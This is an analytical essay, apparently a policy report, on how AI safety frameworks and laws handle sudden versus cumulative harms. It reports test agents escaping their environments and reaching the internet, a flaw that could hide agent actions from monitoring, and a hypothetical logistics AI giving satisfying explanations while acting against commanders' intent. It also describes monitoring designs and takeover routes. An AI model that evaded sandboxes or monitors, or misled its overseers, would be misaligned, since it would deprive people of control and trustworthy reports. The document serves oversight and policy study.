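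Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection to helping models recognise malicious requests by giving them more information about users. A chatbot might judge a request better if it could read the user's web searches, but this would break the basic computer security principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

Fear of sudden attacks has led to more government surveillance before. Kapoor and Narayanan note that bombings after the invention of dynamite encouraged the growth of FBI surveillance. The American government later restricted exports of encryption software and proposed a system that would let it read any private message. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking, so the measure against crime would have left everyone less secure.

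Defensive AI tools carry a different danger, because tools that find flaws to repair can also help attackers find flaws to exploit. Jha and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by incompetent systems, such as biased predictive policing, and harm caused by highly competent ones. Making a model more competent reduces its mistakes but increases the harm it could do if its user, or the model itself, had hostile aims.

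Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about software security. Programs that automatically search for flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also write that the earlier shift to networked computers briefly gave attackers a large advantage, and that worms caused billions of dollars in damage.

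A discovery at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows both the benefit and the danger of using AI agents to find security flaws. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. If criminals' agents had found it first, the criminals would have had a way into a great many systems.

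### Measures that can serve both aims

Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be like, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Incident reporting can help against both sudden catastrophes and cumulative harm. A single report can expose a weakness that other companies share, as when OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find its own breaches, and thousands of reports together can show that small harms are becoming more common.

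Warning people about a weakness and measuring a trend require different incident reports. A warning has to be fast and detailed, and it may have to stay private until someone fixes the weakness. Measuring a trend requires consistent definitions and reports of minor cases too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. Someone who gradually becomes more dependent on a chatbot seldom makes the news and may not report anything.

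In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before offering it to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan have doubts about nonproliferation, but they accept that evaluating models before release can give defenders time to prepare. A small first group also limits the harm, sudden or slow, from an unexpected fault.

However, the choice of early users matters. Security specialists can find and repair software flaws, but their experience would reveal little about how lonely teenagers will use the model.

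Slower development could help against both kinds of failure by giving people more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay that makes this argument about loss of control, mass unemployment, concentrated power and governments that cannot keep up. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that delaying superintelligence gives society time to prepare. Larsen, who also advocates a slowdown, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

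### What the pauses of 2026 were for

AI companies made several shorter pauses in 2026, all of them voluntary.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training of frontier models | The Hugging Face intrusion, and early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
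| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | Time to improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

OpenAI made both of its pauses in response to sudden dangers. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the safety work as securing its research environments, monitoring its models' written reasoning and studying alignment.

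The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that test agents found ways to escape their environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses during the September pause. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found other flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

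Anthropic's delay, which its chief executive announced on 30 November, was a precaution mainly against sudden dangers, such as the theft of a model or the training of a misaligned one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* mentions a worrying trend that METR had found a few weeks earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

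These pauses did little to reduce cumulative harm, because they delayed future models while people kept using existing ones. Delaying training doesn't stop an existing chatbot from reinforcing a delusion or a firm from replacing its accountants. Anthropic even released two new models on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. To slow cumulative harm, a company would have to limit how it deploys models or the uses it sells them for.

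### Proposals to pace development

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for outside evaluators inside companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and for coordination with China. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth's comparison of pacing with a pause, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

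The White House then published a voluntary accord, which six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under dates agreed on 3 December, the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The controls include monitoring to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they too deal mainly with sudden failures. The accord doesn't itself slow development.

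In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. The laws would also slow the use of AI to build better AI by barring a significantly more capable model from helping to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

A waiting period could affect both kinds of danger, because it gives developers time to find a hidden fault before a model influences the next one and postpones the social effects of more capable AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a rule requiring a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they assume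 that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Five months could be enough to make a useful difference to engineers repairing a security system, but it gives workers such as accountants little time to train for another career.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closer to addressing gradual disempowerment. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that OpenAI also worries about obedient systems, because people could lose control of a system whose decisions they no longer understand. OpenAI wants safeguards in place before AI crosses each of a series of thresholds. But a limit on ability would not stop people from handing decisions to systems below that limit.

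### Objections to slowing down

Lifland thinks the measures are too weak. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training run is on hold. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher. He believes that safety requires many years of slower development and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement.

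Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He considers even six weeks a substantial amount of time, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) adds the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as domestic obstacles.

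Outsiders also struggle to check whether a pause is real. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company will decide for itself when it is ready. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work. Evaluators with employee-level access could check some of this. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

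Slowing every use of AI could also weaken defences. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policies may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defensive abilities while adversaries improve their offensive ones. A company can avoid part of this problem by pausing only some uses. During its September pause, OpenAI still used agents to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

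A longer slowdown would need somebody with the power to enforce it. thezvi supports steering development collectively but accepts that there are reasons to worry about who would be in control. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to faster ones, but also describes competition as a protection against concentrated power. If the largest developers wrote those standards, they could use them to exclude smaller rivals, and a measure meant to give society more time would leave it dependent on fewer companies.

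## Which of the two kinds do company policies and laws cover?

Most existing AI safety standards concentrate on harms that happen all at once. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the early choice of which harms to cover determines which impacts get attention and how an organisation measures success. One of their example safety goals is "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A company could meet that goal while thousands of small failures together shortened many lives. Most standards are still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn them into law.

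Suppose a million people follow an AI system's financial advice and each loses $2,000 over two years, or about $2.74 a day. Few would notice the loss on any one day, but together they would lose $2 billion.

Three company policies might cover this loss: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3 on, and the Frontier Safety Framework, to which Google DeepMind (2025) added a section on harmful manipulation. The laws include California's SB 53 (text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, and the European Union's AI Act.

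| Policy or law | Harm it covers | Can many small harms qualify together? | The $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, if "instantaneous or irremediable" | Yes, if nobody could feasibly repair the harm | Not covered, because it is too small and people could be repaid |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly harm from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | Only if they arise in one of these ways | Not covered |
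| Google DeepMind's section on manipulation | Severe harm from misuse that changes people's beliefs and behaviour | Yes | Covered only if somebody used the model to manipulate people and the harm counts as severe |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | Only if they count as one incident | Not covered, although it is large enough |
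| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | As in California | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market, specific to the most capable models | Yes | Arguable |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment, among other things | Unclear | Doubtful |

### OpenAI's five criteria

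OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if its risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning people could not have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

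Slow harms can still meet the last criterion, because they can be irremediable too. OpenAI included AI self-improvement for that reason, describing it as a potentially irremediable acceleration that would be hard to track. Although the framework is aimed at catastrophes, one of its signs that a model has reached the "Critical" level of self-improvement is a trend, in which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

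Many small attacks can also add up to a tracked risk. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. OpenAI is concerned partly about the volume of attacks, even if none is of a new kind.

The financial loss is too small to meet the threshold, since $2 billion is at most 1% of "hundreds of billions". It would reach $200 billion if 100 million people lost $2,000 each, which is conceivable for a chatbot with over 800 million weekly users. Even then, the loss would build up slowly and somebody could in principle repay it, so it would probably fail the last criterion.

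Gradual disempowerment would be irremediable if people could never regain their influence. But nobody has a test that shows how much a new model would contribute to it, and a loss of influence can't be counted in deaths or money. To bring it into the framework, a company would have to change how it defines severe harm and find something to measure, since deleting the word "instantaneous" would make no difference.

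OpenAI has a list of "Research Categories" for areas that don't yet meet all five criteria, and it promises to develop threat models and tests for them. One category covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for instance by gradually planting weaknesses in the code. None of the five categories concerns cumulative harms to society, although the list could include them.

### Where persuasion went

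Persuasion was a tracked category in the framework's first version, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would address them through its rules for models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported technical standards and state laws for labelling where content comes from.

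thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. Many aspects of persuasion do call for a response from society, he accepts, but that doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own part. The first version had set a Critical threshold at content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A company can test for an ability like that before release, even though it can't test how an election would turn out.

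Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025 and added manipulation to its framework. Its definition covers models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially "over the course of interactions with the model". This fits slow harm unusually well, because no single message has to cause the damage. However, the change must occur in what the company calls high-stakes contexts and lead to additional harm "at severe scale". The $2 billion loss might qualify if a broker used a chatbot to talk a million customers into bad investments over many conversations, but it would not qualify if the chatbot was simply wrong, because nobody would have misused it.

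Anthropic's policy is closer to OpenAI's. Sabotage can be cumulative, since a model could ruin a research project through many small faults that each look like a mistake. But poor financial advice involves no weapon, sabotage or automated research.

### What changed after August 2026

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. The changes OpenAI described that day concern monitoring, alignment and security, and none deals with cumulative harm.

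The company designed its new monitoring for sudden incidents. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule can only apply when something goes wrong at an identifiable moment, and there is no such moment when a person slowly comes to depend on a chatbot.

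OpenAI kept applying the existing framework in the meantime. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release, again mainly containment, alignment, blocking and monitoring.

The closest thing to a policy on cumulative harm is in a different document, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October. One of its five values is now human agency, and models should help users make their own decisions. This addresses the handing over of judgement that Sharma and colleagues measured. But OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, and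 the value does not set a threshold that can stop a release.

### One incident or a million?

In California, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying, damaging or taking property worth over $1 billion. All of that harm must come from a "single incident", which must also be of a listed kind. As Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) summarises them, these include:

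- help with creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's evasion of its developer's control.

An AI agent that broke into a bank and stole $1.1 billion in one night would meet every part of this definition. The financial advice costs people almost twice as much but does not meet two parts of it, because the losses come from a million people's decisions and the model has committed no crime.

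A lawyer might argue that there was only one incident. If a faulty update caused all the bad advice, its release could be the incident and the losses its consequences. The argument is weaker if the advice was slightly poor from the beginning and nobody can say when it went wrong. The law doesn't settle how much time or how many victims one incident can include. Even a court that accepted the argument would find that ordinary advice was not on the list.

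The requirement for a single incident would matter more if the model were dishonest. Suppose an agent working without supervision cheated a million people out of $2,000 each over two years and kept the money in an account it controlled. That might count as theft, so the case would depend on whether the million thefts were one incident. If they were counted separately, a criminal or an AI system would have a reason to spread thefts out over time.

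The bill's lists and thresholds changed during drafting. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 people harmed and referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The final text lowered the number of people but did not make it easier to count separate incidents together.

New York's original RAISE Act also used a threshold of 100 people and the phrase "rights in money or property", but it did not limit critical harm to a single incident. It required the harm to come from a weapon or from autonomous conduct that would be a crime, so even that version would not have covered the financial advice. The amended law is closer to California's. Removing the words "single incident" from either law would extend it to slow theft, but not to slow damage from a system that does nothing criminal.

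### The European definition

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not require the harm to be sudden, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU's market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

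The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, including speed, a tendency to compound and difficulty of reversal. A fast risk is more likely to count as systemic, but a slow one can count too.

If the million investors lived in Europe, the reach of the model would support treating their losses as a systemic risk. The phrase "high-impact capabilities" complicates this, because people got bad financial advice long before advanced AI, and a small, cheap model can give it too. A developer could reasonably argue that the risk is therefore not specific to the most capable models. A regulator could reasonably reply that people follow the advice because a very capable model gives it so persuasively.

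The Act defines a serious incident more narrowly, as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A loss of $2,000 is not obviously serious harm to property, and the definition has no rule on whether a company should add a million such losses together.

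Fundamental rights are the exception, since the definition sets no minimum number of victims for them. If a bank's model rejected loan applicants because of their ethnic origin, even one rejection might qualify, and an authority could then investigate and find the others. So in Europe, slow harm is much easier to report when it results from unlawful acts than when it results from lawful but unhelpful ones.

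The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European and the Californian requirements, and it uses the same four categories. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

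The governance framework sets out three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for three of the four risks, though most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI is in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk, and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, where the damage depends on who runs the campaign and who sees it. But it means that a European duty wide enough to include a slow harm has not yet produced a manipulation threshold that could stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

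### Who would have to test, report or act?

In California, nobody would have to test for the financial losses. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, large developers must publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model before deploying it. A frontier model is one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and a large developer is one with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. A small company that built an investment app on somebody else's model would normally have none of these duties, even though it would be the one dealing with the customers.

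In Europe, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The developer would first have to decide that the losses from the financial advice were a systemic risk. If it decided they were not, the European Commission's AI Office could disagree, but only if it knew about the losses.

Slow, cumulative harm might go unnoticed. OpenAI's governance framework lists several ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees' warnings, users' complaints, regulators and the press. Staff then assess whether "the event" is a safety incident and how severe it is. They would probably rate a complaint involving $2,000 as low in severity, and do the same for the next ten thousand unless somebody counted them together.

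The victims could not easily prove their losses either. If ordinary luck typically moves a person's savings by $10,000 up or down over two years, someone who is $2,000 worse off can't tell whether the advice was to blame. But luck would typically move the average for a random group of 10,000 users by only about $100, so a loss of $2,000 each would stand out against the average for similar people who had not followed the advice. Anyone making this comparison would need permission to combine the AI company's conversations with the banks' account balances, and would have to check that users and non-users were otherwise alike.

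Other laws might still apply. A financial regulator could act if the company gave personal investment advice without a licence, and consumer protection agencies could act if it had exaggerated how good the advice was. The investors might sue as a group. These remedies mostly apply after people have lost the money, and they work less well if the company was honest and its advice was merely worse than average.

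### The case for narrow definitions

OpenAI sets a high bar for the risks its catastrophe framework tracks, so that the most severe ones get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. That work has addressed cumulative harms too. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and later added tests for emotional reliance, although neither problem falls under a tracked category. A company's framework for catastrophes therefore doesn't cover all of its safety work, but the company can drop measures outside the framework more quietly than those within it.

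Clear thresholds also lead companies to act. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. A finding that a model might be weakening people's judgement would be unlikely to lead to a similar response, because staff would not know which jobs to pause or what would allow them to resume.

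The safeguards also take substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. A company that had to apply such measures to every possible harm would probably apply them all less well.

The argument from clarity has limits, because "single incident" is itself ambiguous. A faulty update that harms a million people could count as one incident or a million. A rule that covered losses above $1 billion in any twelve months would be no vaguer, and the financial advice would reach that figure if the losses were spread evenly and rose only slightly. The main difficulty with cumulative harm is establishing that the model caused it, and a narrow legal definition doesn't make that easier.

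The California Legislature's *SB 53* overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 only where they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could still regulate financial chatbots, as far as this law is concerned. The argument that other laws deal with ordinary harm is strongest for subjects such as finance, which already have regulators, licences and records. It is weakest for harms such as emotional dependence or a doctor's loss of skill, which may break no law and cause no financial loss that can be totalled.

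Legislators could keep the strict definition for duties that stop a release and add a lighter duty to report totals. American car makers already have to send the safety regulator regular counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, as well as reports of deaths and injuries, so that it can spot a defect that no single complaint would reveal. An AI company could likewise report how many users complained of financial loss or showed signs of dependence, without having to prove that its model was the cause. The regulator would see only the harms that the form asks about, and companies that looked harder for harm would report more of it.

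SB 53 contains a procedure for keeping the law up to date, but it probably won't change the definition of "catastrophic risk". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that a state agency must recommend changes to key definitions every year, and argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards themselves. The California agency has to review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not that of "catastrophic risk", so legislators would have to revisit that definition on their own initiative.

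## Which failures do both sets of safeguards miss?

Both sets of safeguards would probably miss some failures even if the law defined catastrophe much more broadly. In one kind, slow damage leaves a society too weak to survive a shock that it would otherwise have survived. Other failures build up faster than anyone compiles trend data, happen inside a company before it releases a product, or result from so many developers' products that no one is responsible for the total harm.

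### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" combines slow erosion with a sudden shock. By 2040, AI agents run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet. Five kinds of harm have been building up for years:

- manipulation, as fake videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate almost impossible;
- insecurity, as criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens;
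- surveillance and loss of trust, as people censor themselves in case somebody is watching;
- economic disruption, as automation destroys jobs, companies resist the taxes that would support the unemployed, and the world splits into rival trading blocs;
- rights violations, as AI systems single people out for discriminatory scrutiny.

In one scenario, a coordinated AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

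A developer looking for a system that could end civilisation by itself would not find one in this scenario. Trend monitoring might show each of the five harms getting worse, but not how they would interact in a blackout.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) imagines a smaller case, in which a defence ministry lets an AI system manage military supplies. Over six months the system buys and reroutes them in ways commanders did not intend, and its explanations satisfy the staff who question it. The damage becomes clear only when a real disruption leaves forward positions short of supplies. This case is hypothetical too, but it doesn't require a worldwide collapse, and a ministry could look for the weakness by rehearsing a disruption.

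Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her account, one of which is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global. But the world economy recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is little evidence that a global crisis would be permanent.

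The other objection is that the combined effect of many small disruptions is too complex to track or predict. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it directs attention to what people should monitor, such as thresholds and compounding effects. But she doesn't specify which signals would show that a society was close to a threshold, so her reply is mainly a plan for research.

### What erosion does to the risk

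A simple model shows how much the erosion of a society's resilience can matter. Shocks of different sizes strike the society, which collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience, R. The sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small shocks are common and large ones are rare. The chance that a given shock exceeds R is e^−R.

| Resilience | Chance that a given shock is fatal | Chance of collapse over 10 shocks | Chance of collapse over 5 shocks |
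|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 40% | 23% |

When resilience falls from 5 to 3, each shock becomes about seven times as likely to be fatal. At a resilience of 3, halving the number of shocks from ten to five lowers the chance of collapse from 40% to 23%. Stopping the erosion at 4 keeps each shock's chance of being fatal at 1.8%, and the chance of collapse over ten shocks at 17%. Doing both lowers the chance of collapse to 8.8%.

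The model also shows why safeguards against decisive failures can miss this danger. About 86% of the shocks that would destroy a society with a resilience of 3 are smaller than 5, and safeguards that stop only the shocks that would destroy a healthy society would stop none of these. Past survival is not very reassuring either, since even the weakened society has a 60% chance of surviving ten shocks.

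These figures depend on strong assumptions. The model treats resilience as a single number and shocks as independent of one another, and it allows no partial collapse. A shock that society survives does not weaken it further, whereas in the perfect storm each disruption makes the next one worse. The model also leaves out learning from past shocks, repair, and the organised resistance that Jedlička expects.

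The distribution of shock sizes also matters. If the chance of a shock larger than x is 1/(1 + x)², the mean is still 1 but very large shocks are more common. The chance that a shock is fatal then rises from 2.8% at a resilience of 5 to 6.3% at 3. Stopping the erosion at 4 would lower it from 6.3% to 4.0%, a cut of less than half, so halving the number of shocks would help more. There have been too few AI-related disasters to tell which distribution is closer to the truth.

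### Joining two kinds of oversight

Kasirzadeh wants to connect the separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks, because harms can accumulate unnoticed in the gaps between them. She recommends sector bodies for accumulative risks and a central authority for decisive ones, and proposes a tiered framework to join the two.

In the model's terms, the sector bodies would estimate resilience and the central authority would try to prevent shocks. They need each other's information because the number of shocks a society can tolerate depends on its resilience. At a resilience of 3, a society can tolerate only about a seventh as many shocks as at 5 for the same risk. A central authority that knew resilience had fallen could therefore demand stricter safeguards, even if the AI systems had become no more dangerous.

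The weakness of the proposal is that nobody has set the thresholds. Kasirzadeh suggests basing them on risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and updating them regularly, but leaves their values to other research. She also doesn't say who would act if every sector reported a tolerable decline but the combined declines were dangerous.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or weakens the ability of people and institutions to detect, contest and correct errors. A system can reduce errors and still weaken this ability. For example, the staff of a hospital might make 100 errors a month and catch 95% of them, leaving five. If an AI system cuts the number of errors to 50 but the staff grow less watchful and catch only 80%, ten remain. A review of this hospital could find the problem, but a review of one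 product would show only that product's contribution to the decline across society.

### Survival stories about sudden risks

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that accounts of how humanity might survive AI consider mainly decisive risks. She is responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe four ways humanity might survive: technical limits keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, society bans dangerous AI, AI systems have goals compatible with human survival, or safety measures work perfectly.

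In their model, technical limits on powerful AI would be enough to avoid the other dangers. Vredenburgh objects that these limits would not necessarily be enough if the risk accumulates, because widespread use of AI systems with limited ability could still weaken the economy, politics and the military until some event set off a collapse.

Cappelen and colleagues also think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees for decisive risks but doubts that accidents would give warning of some accumulative ones. She gives the example of banks, which gradually held less cash after decades of deregulation. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from others, no banks failed, so there was no pressure for stricter rules. By the time an accident revealed the weakness, the whole system was vulnerable.

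The precautionary principle would not reliably help either. Roughly, under this principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But each new use of AI may add very little risk, and the principle doesn't determine whether to judge decisions separately or together. Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds to waiting for an accident. A regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak, hoping that a disaster would build support for a ban, would be using the victims as a means to help others.

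Vredenburgh's remedy is to test society's resilience before anything goes wrong. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how sudden changes in financial conditions would affect banks. A similar exercise could estimate how hospitals, courts and power companies would cope if a widely used AI service failed for a week. Central banks can check their results against capital requirements, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a whole society. Vredenburgh accepts that researchers still have to develop tests of societal resilience. Stress tests also cover only the shocks that their designers thought to include.

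### Routes around the barriers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines six barriers that could stop a dangerous AI system from causing permanent catastrophe: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. One effective barrier can be enough if it acts on the relevant mechanism in time, but some routes to catastrophe bypass or defeat particular barriers.

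| Route | Barrier that may fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody misuses an obedient model | Alignment | The model does what the user wants |
| People act on advice from a text-only model | Containment | The model doesn't need access to tools or networks |
| Companies compete to release models | Governance | A company finds the danger but releases its model because it expects its rivals to go ahead |
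| Essential services depend on a system | Intervention | Operators can't safely switch it off |
| People gradually lose influence | Recovery after a catastrophe | There may be no catastrophe to recover from |

Several safeguards can also fail together if they rely on the same data, institutions or mistaken assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend choosing safeguards to suit each route to harm. For a gradual loss of human influence, this means keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and the right to contest decisions. But somebody has to pay for the expertise and backup systems during the years when AI works well. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't estimate how likely any route is.

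Most tests of these safeguards cover one system at a time, so they may reveal little about what happens when many systems act at once.

### Many agents and a few hours

Suppose a bank automatically approves payments of less than $1,000. One morning, 200,000 customers' AI agents each move $900 to another bank in response to the same rumour. Within an hour, the bank has lost $180 million in deposits. If the customers had moved the same money evenly over 30 days, the bank would have lost $6 million a day and had time to raise cash. A check on each payment would find nothing wrong, and monthly statistics would come too late.

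The evidence so far concerns the conditions for such an event. *When Agents Talk* (2026) analysed more than 228,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents exchanged tools, strategies and instructions, and adversarial material often appeared in mainstream communities. Many agents can act outside the site, so one message could in principle affect a large number of them, but the study does not establish when instructions on Moltbook lead to coordinated action elsewhere. The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion did share information that helped them get out of their test environment.

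A test with few agents can also miss what a large population would do. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) adapts a biological model of population growth to AI agents, which can multiply by starting new copies or recruiting existing systems. If collaboration makes larger groups better at adding agents, a population above some threshold can grow while a smaller one shrinks, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

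Suppose operators shut down 10% of the agents each day, and the agents' daily growth rate before these losses is one percentage point for every 100 agents. A group of 500 would shrink because it adds only 5% a day, while a group of 2,000 would grow because it adds 20%. A developer who tested 500 agents would see no danger. This is a minimal model, and nobody knows whether real agents collaborate strongly enough to cross such a threshold.

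One remedy is to monitor the agents' combined activity in real time. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 tools available to agents, suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how much their actions cluster in time, and early signs of stress in payment systems. Its own data cover which tools exist but not how often agents use them. General-purpose tools are another problem, because knowing that an agent used a web browser doesn't reveal what it did there.

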